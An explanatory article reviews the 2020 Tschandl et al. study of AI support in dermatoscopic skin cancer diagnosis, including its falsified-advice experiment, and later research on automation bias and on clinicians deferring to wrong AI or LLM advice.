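# Faulty AI advice and dermatologists' errors: the 2020 skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues

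## How the study worked and what correct advice did

Advice from a fairly accurate AI raised the share of skin lesions that clinicians diagnosed correctly from 63.6% to 77.0%, with the largest gains among the least experienced. When the researchers altered the advice so that it favoured a wrong diagnosis, clinicians at every level of experience did worse than they had alone.

Both results come from *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, which Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and thirteen co-authors published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. Most earlier research had compared AI with doctors to see which diagnosed better. This group, led from the Medical University of Vienna, wanted to know how seeing the AI's opinion affects a doctor's diagnosis, and whether it matters how the software presents that opinion.

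### Pigmented lesions, classifiers and automation bias

A pigmented skin lesion is a coloured spot or growth on the skin. Most, such as moles, are harmless, but a few are melanomas, the deadliest type of skin cancer. Doctors examine them through a dermatoscope, a lighted handheld magnifier that reduces glare from the skin's surface and makes the pigment patterns and blood vessels underneath easier to see. According to a 2026 review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, adding a dermatoscope to a visual examination raised sensitivity (the share of diseased lesions detected) from 70.5% to 82.6%, though the benefit depends heavily on the user's training.

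Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, point out that two malignant lesions may need different treatment on a different timescale, so doctors need to do more than tell malignant from benign. They sorted pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses, which together cover more than 95% of those that doctors at their two clinics see. The malignant group consists of melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (which rarely spreads but destroys tissue if untreated), and a class that combines actinic keratosis with intraepithelial carcinoma (early growths, usually due to sun damage, that can progress to invasive cancer). The benign diagnoses are melanocytic nevi (moles), benign keratoses such as age spots, dermatofibromas (small fibrous growths) and vascular lesions.

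An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs a percentage for each diagnosis it has learned. For example, it might output 70% for melanoma, 20% for nevus and a total of 10% for the other five diagnoses. These percentages are called multiclass probabilities and always add up to 100%. The diagnosis with the highest percentage is the classifier's answer. This type of classifier cannot answer "none of these".

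Giving such output to a clinician raises a worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to aviation research. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information, from omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not alert them to it.

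Skitka produced both kinds of error in a simplified flight simulator with 80 students. Half of them had a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time, and they knew that the aid could fail but their gauges could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

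The same pattern appears in medical tasks. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs with software that sometimes failed to warn about a dangerous prescription or wrongly warned about a safe one. With this faulty software, the students missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% without software. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% without software.

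The 2020 skin cancer paper never uses the term "automation bias", but its experiment with faulty advice tests for commission errors. The experiment could not test for omission errors in Skitka's sense, because the software gave advice on every image and raters never had the chance to overlook something it left unmarked.

### The network, the raters and the task

The AI was a ResNet34, a standard image-recognition network with 34 layers. Tschandl and colleagues took a version already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscopic images from Vienna and from a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses of more than half of the lesions under the microscope. The other diagnoses were based on long follow-up, expert consensus or microscopic imaging of living skin.

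On a separate public test set, the network reached a mean recall of 77.7% and an accuracy of 80.3%. Mean recall is the share of images the network labels correctly within each of the seven diagnoses, averaged with equal weight. The distinction matters because nevi make up 809 of the 1,412 test images the study used, so a program that always answered "nevus" would score 57% on accuracy but only 14% on mean recall. By either measure, this was a good network for its day, in the top quarter of the algorithms that other groups had tested on the same images and better than most human raters.

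In studies like this one, a rater is anyone who diagnoses the images. The main experiment had 302 raters from 41 countries: 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents, 38 general practitioners and 18 others. The researchers recruited them through the mailing lists and social media of an international dermoscopy society, so the raters were people with an interest in dermoscopy. Raters reported their own experience, and the researchers used screening tests to check whether their skill matched it. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a blog post about the project, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler explain that they turned the diagnostic task into an online game to attract as many experts as possible.

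Each round of the game had 28 images, four for each of the seven diagnoses. Raters diagnosed each image without help, then saw one kind of support and diagnosed it again. This order, called human-first, lets each rater's accuracy with advice be compared with their own unaided accuracy. The net gain is accuracy with advice minus unaided accuracy, in percentage points. The group collected 13,428 ratings between May 2019 and January 2020.

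The advice was the network's real output, including its mistakes, so "correct advice" here means advice that was right somewhat more than three-quarters of the time.

### Which form of advice helped

The researchers compared four kinds of support. Three came from the same network, and the fourth from 511 people who had rated images in an earlier study.

| Support | What the rater saw | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
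|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass probabilities (AI) | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose by 13.3 points |
| Malignancy probability (AI) | A single percentage for "malignant" | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images (AI) | The four closest matches from each diagnosis, with the diagnosis known | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Multiclass probabilities (crowd) | How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Rose |

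Only multiclass probabilities helped raters, whether they came from an AI or a crowd. For the AI version, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 11.5 to 15.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The second look at the image does not explain it either, because raters who saw a malignancy probability or a set of similar images also looked twice and did not improve.

Tschandl and colleagues attribute these results to how well the form of the advice matched the task. Raters had to choose among seven diagnoses. A figure of 84% for malignancy makes a nevus unlikely but does not help distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. It might work well for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy, but raters were not asked to make one. Similar images contain information about the specific diagnosis, but raters had to extract it by comparing up to 28 thumbnails with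 the case. This took them about three times as long as working unaided, and they opened fewer thumbnails as the game went on. The researchers leave open whether a better way of showing similar images would help more.

When raters changed a diagnosis, they almost always switched to the network's top choice, and they did so more readily when the network gave that choice a much higher percentage than their original diagnosis. Raters who kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's top choice had usually picked the one it ranked second or third.

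The 13-point gain may not carry over to a clinic, because the batches were balanced across diagnoses. The largest gain, 31.5 points, came on pigmented actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma, which made up a seventh of every batch but only 43 of the 1,412 test images. By rough arithmetic, that class accounted for a third of the overall gain. The average benefit could be quite different in a practice where most lesions are nevi, and Tschandl and colleagues say that support should suit the expected frequency of each disease.

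Tschandl and colleagues also tried the advice in smaller tests closer to clinical practice. Eleven physicians unknowingly re-diagnosed suspicious lesions of patients they had seen in person, and the AI's probabilities raised their rate of correct diagnoses from 55.6% to 75.0%. The physicians switched from cutting out to monitoring 7 of 45 benign lesions, and the researchers found no offsetting harm among the malignant ones. In a telemedicine test with photographs that patients had taken themselves, AI support brought less experienced raters up to expert level, although that sample contained no melanomas.

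### Experience and confidence

Less experienced raters tended to gain more. The correlation between experience and net gain was statistically significant but weak, at −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.07), so experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in gain between raters. Some of the correlation is probably due to less experienced raters starting with lower accuracy, which left them more room to improve. A rater who gets 80% of cases right unaided can gain at most 20 percentage points, while one who gets 50% right can gain up to 50.

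Raters with less than a year of dermatoscopy experience also changed their first diagnosis more often, in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts, who had more than ten years. The beginners tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they had seemed sure.

Experts benefited from the AI only when they were unsure, gaining 13.4 points, about as much as the average rater gained overall. When they were confident, the net change was effectively zero (−0.7 points, confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). When the network's top choice contradicted them, they deferred to it in 53.9% of cases if unsure and 29.8% if confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it.

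This result is weaker evidence because the expert group had only 15 members and the intervals around 53.9% and 29.8% overlap. A larger problem is that the researchers inferred the raters' confidence from their speed instead of asking them. They counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's own average, and as not confident if it was slower. Speed surely has some relation to confidence, but it also depends heavily on the image. An expert answers a textbook case quickly and correctly, which leaves nothing for the AI to improve. The split may therefore separate easy images from hard ones as much as it separates sure clinicians from unsure ones.

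### Did clinicians with AI beat the AI alone?

The authors write in the abstract that good AI support "improves diagnostic accuracy over that of either AI or physicians alone". The results support the comparison with physicians alone, but whether they support the comparison with AI alone depends on what counts as collaboration.

Clinicians who made their own decisions after seeing the network's probabilities reached 77.0% accuracy. Because each diagnosis appeared equally often in their batches, the fair comparison is with the network's mean recall, which was 77.7% (confidence interval 70.3% to 85.1%). The assisted clinicians did no better than the network, and on average they would have scored about the same by copying its top choice.

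Combining several people's ratings with the network's output did beat the network alone. For 600 images that had at least three ratings each, the researchers simulated small groups by repeatedly drawing three to five ratings at random. A single rater was right on 64.8% of these images, the group's most common answer on 73.7%, and the network alone on 76.9%. The researchers then averaged the group's votes with the network's probabilities. For example, if four raters out of five say melanoma and one says nevus, while the network gives melanoma a 30% probability and nevus 60%, the averages are 55% for melanoma and 40% for nevus, so the combined diagnosis is melanoma. This combination was right on 81.0% of the images (95% confidence interval 78.2% to 83.9%), about four percentage points better than the network.

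The simulated groups' advantage over the AI therefore came from combining several people's judgments arithmetically, not from anyone weighing the AI's opinion and changing their mind. This approach requires at least three clinicians per image, and Tschandl and colleagues concede that a crowd, unlike software, is not available on demand.

Later evidence from other fields fits this reading. Researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found augmentation on average but no synergy. Most of the systems it covered were older, non-generative AI, like the Vienna network. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar meta-analysis for generative AI, with results from 420 papers.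 People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The assisted raters of 2020 look typical, though results varied widely between experiments in both meta-analyses, and neither average rules out synergy in a particular task.

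*Beyond AI advice*, a newer paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), also supports pooling. It tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Across ten datasets, two of them on skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists, this was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The procedure did better because people adopted the answer of a correct AI that contradicted them only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. The second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure improved accuracy overall only because the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had received the AI's advice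 directly.

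## What happened when the advice was made wrong

On 15 January 2020, the day the main experiment closed, Tschandl and colleagues opened a follow-up in which they falsified some of the advice to test how a malfunctioning AI would affect clinicians' accuracy. They added this follow-up late in the project. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, they credit the journal's reviewers and editor with helping them expand the project to more scenarios, including one they call "rogue" AI.

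### How the researchers falsified the advice

The researchers took images that the network had diagnosed correctly and switched the percentages so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Nothing in the display showed raters that the percentages had been changed.

In an invented case, the lesion is a melanoma and the network gives that diagnosis 72%. The table shows the percentages before the switch and after two of the six possible switches. It assumes the simplest version of the procedure, which swaps the percentages of the correct diagnosis and a randomly chosen one.

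| Diagnosis | Real output | Switched with dermatofibroma | Switched with nevus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (correct) | 72% | 1% | 15% |
| Nevus | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| Benign keratosis | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Dermatofibroma | 1% | 72% | 1% |
| Vascular lesion | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each test had 17 images. Seven, one for each diagnosis, came with unaltered advice, and two came with faulty advice. The other eight, used for the telemedicine test, were photographs that patients had taken themselves. Raters again diagnosed each image on their own before they saw the percentages. When the follow-up closed on 18 February, 155 raters had taken part.

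### From a gain to a loss

The median rater's accuracy rose 9.5 percentage points with unaltered advice and fell 6.3 points with faulty advice. Chance is very unlikely to explain either result. Raters had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the fall means that some of them changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Accuracy was almost certain to fall. The faulty advice never favoured the right diagnosis, so raters who deferred to it even occasionally would lose accuracy, and it could help only if a rater reconsidered and happened to choose the right answer. The size of the fall is more informative. If these raters started near the 63.6% unaided accuracy of the main experiment, a loss of 6.3 points means they gave up roughly one in ten of their correct diagnoses. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a later mammography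 experiment that found much larger falls, so the figure may be specific to this task.

Tschandl and colleagues attribute the loss to trust. Raters need some trust in the AI to benefit from it, and the same trust leaves them vulnerable when it fails. This is plausible, but they did not measure trust, and raters who weighed the advice sensibly would show the same pattern. Raters have good reason to listen to an adviser who is right more than three-quarters of the time, at least when unsure, but anyone who listens will sometimes be misled. If either explanation is right, the raters who gained most from regular advice should also have lost most from faulty advice, but the researchers do not report that comparison. They also leave open whether explaining the AI's output would reduce the harm.

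### Were experts misled too?

In the abstract, the researchers write that faulty AI "can mislead the entire spectrum of clinicians, including experts". The evidence about experts is thin. Only 14 of the 155 raters had more than ten years of experience, and each test gave them just two faulty images. On two images, a person's accuracy can only change in steps of 50 points, so an individual result means little unless that person took the test several times. (The overall median of 6.3 points implies that many raters did.)

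The article plots the results by experience group, and the researchers interpret the plot as showing that every group was susceptible. But they report no separate result for experts in the text, and their significance test pools all raters, 65 of whom had less than a year of experience. The plot's group sizes for faulty advice add up to 152 raters, while the caption gives 155. The three missing raters come from the two least experienced groups, so the discrepancy does not affect the experts' results.

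These results suggest that long experience did not fully protect people from faulty advice. But 14 people are too few to tell whether experts' accuracy fell less than beginners'.

### How realistic the faults were

The researchers had two real faults in mind. The more likely one is that a clinic gives the AI images unlike those it was trained on. For example, their own network's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on the patients' photographs, which included poor-quality images and types of lesion missing from its training data. The other fault, which they consider more remote, is an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an image to make the classifier fail.

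Faults of the first kind can follow a pattern. Combalia and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested 25 leading algorithms on categories of lesion absent from the training data. The algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant. The faulty advice in the 2020 study had no pattern, because the researchers chose the wrong diagnosis at random.

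That may have made the faulty advice easier to reject than a real error. When a network mistakes a melanoma for a nevus, a clinician might make the same mistake. But if it assigns a 72% probability to dermatofibroma when the lesion looks nothing like one, an experienced rater has good reason to ignore it. The experiment may therefore understate the harm of real errors.

In another respect it may overstate the harm, because the faulty advice was shown with the confidence of correct answers, and real errors tend to look less certain. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, including Tschandl and Kittler, measured this for a similar network trained on the same images in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023). They used entropy, which is zero when one diagnosis has 100% of the probability and about 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. The median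 over all test images was 0.30 bits, roughly equivalent to a split of 95% and 5% between two diagnoses. For images that the network got wrong, it was 1.13 bits, closer to a split of 65%, 30% and 5%.

Raters in the main experiment changed their diagnoses more readily when the network's top choice had a big lead, so confident faulty advice was probably more persuasive than a typical real error. A simple switch also pushes the correct diagnosis below third place two-thirds of the time, and raters rarely kept a diagnosis that the network ranked that low. It is impossible to tell from the experiment whether the implausible diagnoses or the unusual confidence had the larger effect.

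The researchers did not tell raters where the images came from, and the article mentions no warning that some advice would be false. These conditions are reasonably close to a sudden fault in an AI tool, but clinicians who expect errors might lose less accuracy.

No patient depended on the answers either, which may have made raters less careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without such evidence, experts did a task from their own field. Three of the other nine also used experts in this way, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias may come from participants who have no incentive to check the advice. The raters in the 2020 study were mostly clinicians doing a familiar task,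 but in an online game.

Doctors can perform differently in an experiment than at work, even without AI. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists read the same mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory study. There is little clinical evidence to compare with experiments on AI and skin cancer. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found 11 prospective studies that met their criteria, only one of which reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI.

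Nearly four-fifths of the images in the test set came from Vienna and Queensland, where most patients had light skin. The researchers added images from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina to broaden the range of skin types, but the results may not apply to people with dark skin.

### How much faulty advice would cancel the benefit?

The two medians invite a simple calculation. Let *p* be the share of advice that is faulty. If regular advice adds 9.5 points and faulty advice removes 6.3, the average change in accuracy is

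9.5 × (1 − *p*) − 6.3 × *p*

The net gain from the advice reaches zero when the faulty share, *p*, is 9.5 / (9.5 + 6.3), or about 0.60. Taken at face value, these figures imply that raters would do worse with the AI than without it only if more than about 60% of its advice were faulty.

This calculation is only an illustration and cannot show that the AI is safe. It needs means, but the article reports medians. If three raters lose 0, 6 and 60 points, for example, their median loss is 6 but their mean loss is 22. With that mean loss and the same gain, the break-even point would be 30%.

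The 9.5-point gain already includes the network's ordinary mistakes. On a balanced set of images, the network is wrong about 22% of the time. If 60% of the advice were faulty and the rest had this ordinary error rate, about 69% of all advice would be wrong. Raters would presumably notice and stop following it, which would shrink both the gain and the loss. In the experiment, the researchers falsified the advice on only 2 of 17 images, so raters had much less reason to suspect it.

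Current systems make fewer errors than that, but still many. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test by Anriot and colleagues on 1,117 cases chosen to resemble routine practice, including rare and difficult lesions. An older type of network was right in 56.7% of cases and a newer model in 72.2%.

A bigger problem is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. A missed melanoma can kill the patient, while a needless biopsy usually leaves a small scar. If the harm of losing a correct diagnosis were five times the benefit of gaining one, the break-even point would fall from 60% to 23%.

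Later work by Barata and colleagues shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to safety. Their original network had an average accuracy of 77.8% but detected only 61.4% of melanomas. They then trained a second model on top of it, using rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set according to the harm of each kind of error. Average accuracy barely changed, at 79.2%, but the share of melanomas detected rose to 79.5%. Dermatologists recognised 62.4% of melanomas unaided, 69.4% with advice from the original network and 83.9% with advice from the second model.

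### Wrong labels in a skin cancer clinic

Some clinical systems give wrong labels by design. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026), Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues followed 1,230 suspicious lesions at a hospital dermatology department in North West England, starting in November 2024. Each lesion was assessed by an AI system called DERM. For 318 lesions, the patient went straight from the AI assessment to an in-person appointment and then had a biopsy. DERM's label matched the pathologist's exact diagnosis for 28.6% of these lesions, while the dermatologists' diagnosis matched for 61.6%.

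The break-even calculation implies that advice that is wrong 71% of the time should do more harm than good. But DERM is meant to return the most serious diagnosis it identifies as possible, rather than the most likely one. Marsden, Kemos and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a study of the same system by a team that included its manufacturer. A lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless nevus and a 5% chance of being a melanoma may therefore be labelled "melanoma". That label will usually be wrong, but it makes a cancer less likely to go unexamined.

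The other results reflect this tuning. Earnshaw and colleagues found that, among biopsied lesions with a visible AI label, the AI flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while the dermatologists named cancer as their first diagnosis in 88.5%. The AI's specificity (the share of non-cancers it correctly cleared) was only 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. Counting only biopsied lesions lowers the AI's specificity because it leaves out most of the obviously harmless ones. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported a specificity of 70% to 73% across all lesions at two other hospitals. That result is for the newer of two versions of DERM, though its settings may have differed.

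A few errors in the opposite direction matter more for safety than most of the mismatched labels. The AI called four cancers benign (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas). The hospital found these errors because it had a dermatologist check the AI's proposed discharges. Three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, had the label "actinic keratosis", which was enough to get those patients an appointment at this hospital but might mean a long wait elsewhere.

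The study cannot show whether the wrong labels swayed anyone, because the dermatologists could see the AI's label before making their own diagnosis and there is no record of what they would have said without it. Earnshaw and colleagues worry about automation bias and suggest replacing the specific labels with "malignant", "premalignant" and "benign". Showing only a percentage chance of malignancy did not help the raters in the 2020 study, but broad labels may suit a referral clinic, where the first decision is whether a lesion needs a closer look.

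## Does experience protect clinicians from wrong advice?

Faulty AI advice lowered accuracy in the 2020 study, but the study included too few experts (14) to show whether experience reduced the effect. Researchers have since given two different answers to that question.

One answer is that trained clinicians are largely safe because they can check the advice. A doctor who looks at a rash already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the AI's answer with it, which exposes errors. Someone without training has nothing to compare the answer with, so it becomes the basis of their opinion. Orson Xu, who led the main study behind this argument, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician checks the AI against their own training, "so a bad explanation gets caught". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's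 university department, calls expertise a "firewall".

The other answer is that experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't remove it. Clinicians rely on advice most when they are unsure, which is also when their own diagnosis is least likely to expose an error. On this view, experts are unsure less often than beginners, but it still happens.

### The physicians who seemed immune

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments. Tschandl was a co-author, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the physicians' photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a common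 rash), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer of immune cells in the skin). The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

The wrong advice consisted of real AI errors. The researchers chose images so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12 each lay person saw and about 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw. Participants received the AI's answer with only a confidence figure, with a heat map of the regions that had influenced it, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that answer.

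Lay people's accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice harmed lay people's diagnoses more than right advice helped them, and the AI helped overall only because it was right five times out of six. Advice had the largest effect, whether right or wrong, when it came with a written explanation. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation included the claim that the mole's two halves did not match. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanation wrongly matched the mole's symmetry, colour and border to the criteria for melanoma, but it would seem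 plausible to someone without medical training. When the advice was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the bare answer, though that difference alone could be due to chance. But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations.

Physicians showed no such loss. Under wrong advice, their accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the form of advice, and none of these changes was statistically significant. They gained most from the bare answer (25.8 points) and least from written explanations (17.7 points), although this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong.

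### How many correct answers could they lose?

The physicians' resilience is less impressive because, without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. Wrong advice lowers accuracy by making people give up correct answers, and these physicians had very few to lose.

In a simple model, *a* is a person's unaided accuracy and *s* is the share of disagreements with the AI in which they switch to its answer. Right advice then raises their accuracy by *s* × (1 − *a*), and wrong advice lowers it by *s* × *a*.

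The physicians gained 21.5 points overall. If all of that gain came from the roughly 79% of cases in which the AI was right, they gained about 27 points on those cases. This implies that when right advice contradicted them, they followed it about 31% of the time. If they could not tell right advice from wrong and followed wrong advice just as often, their accuracy under wrong advice would have fallen by 0.31 × 11.5, or about 3.5 points.

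The experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size. Only physicians in the human-first order, about half of the total, gave a diagnosis before they saw the advice. They received wrong advice about 190 times in all. If those images were as hard as the rest, the physicians would have been right beforehand in about 22 of those cases, or five or six for each form of advice. The result therefore doesn't show whether physicians catch any errors in the advice.

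Being able to list three diagnoses may also have protected the physicians. The share of cases in which any of the three was right rose by 43.5 points, twice as much as for the first diagnosis alone. This suggests that physicians often added the AI's answer in second or third place and kept their own at the top. A doctor who must choose one treatment cannot always hedge this way.

Xu and colleagues compared physicians with medical students to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task. They classed participants as "deferential" if they gave correct final answers only when the AI was right, and found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But this measure counts lack of knowledge as deference, so the difference may have arisen because students knew less. Someone who ignores the AI completely, and is right 11.5% of the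 time, has about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every image that came with wrong advice and so being classed as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy, because weak performers are more likely to meet the definition whatever they do with the advice.

Also, the physicians probably don't count as experts here. They had practiced for an average of six years, but in primary care, and the researchers had chosen diseases that primary care doctors often find difficult.

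### Seeing the advice first

The argument that clinicians check advice against their own diagnosis holds only if they have already made one. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing the AI's answer from the start to about half of the participants, who then reviewed each case again with the advice hidden.

The researchers write in the preprint's abstract that this AI-first order led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The detailed results are less clear. Overall final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for lay people or physicians. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher with AI-first, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. But each of the eight combinations of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to three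 or four people.

According to the more cautious published abstract, seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. If the effect is real, experience protects clinicians less when software shows its answer as soon as they open a case.

### Radiologists with a simulated AI

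Sánchez describes the best-known evidence that experience helps only partly, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They were shown suggestions that the researchers had written, but believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

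| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

All three groups did the same task, and their accuracy started high enough to leave room for a large drop. Moderate experience made little difference. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better, but they still got more than half of those ratings wrong.

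These figures overstate the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Part of each difference comes from the help that right suggestions gave the radiologists. The groups were also small, and a real screening system that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. The difference between the groups is more informative than the size of the loss in each.

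Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from "AI" or from a "human expert". It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Some of their apparent overreliance on AI may therefore be an ordinary response to advice. If so, familiarity with AI would not necessarily reduce it.

### Dermatology specialists and real errors

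Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided two of these problems in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, because their participants saw real AI errors and most of them knew the subject well. Tschandl was again a co-author.

The 46 physicians all worked in dermatology, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They then saw answers from CORA, a system in which a language model searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answers. The invitation contained no warning that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

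Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong are more relevant here. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them, or 64.6% (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), and gave it up in the other 17.

These specialists therefore abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them. In the 2020 study, faulty advice reduced raters' correct diagnoses by roughly a tenth. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but plausible errors with citations may well be harder to reject than a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis.

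The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When physicians judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases. Checking the evidence, as experts are supposed to do, often failed when the evidence looked relevant, because a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

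However, physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the passages. With only 48 decisions, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

Chanda and colleagues show that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but they do not report losses in accuracy by experience. Their results are strong evidence that specialists are not immune to wrong advice, though they cannot show whether the most senior specialists resisted it better than the rest.

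### Does training in AI help?

Clinicians might also learn to resist wrong advice by studying how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of physicians with such training, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

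Physicians who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% in the group with errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the errors did not affect performance in the three cases without them, the loss in the other three was about twice the overall difference. Viewing the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

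The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course of this kind. As Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course helped, because the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be because the second group missed out on a benefit, rather than because wrong advice harmed it.

### Do the same people gain and lose most?

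Xu told Zewe that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. The first part of this claim, about who benefits most, is well supported. The evidence includes the 2020 study, which found a weak link between inexperience and gain from AI.

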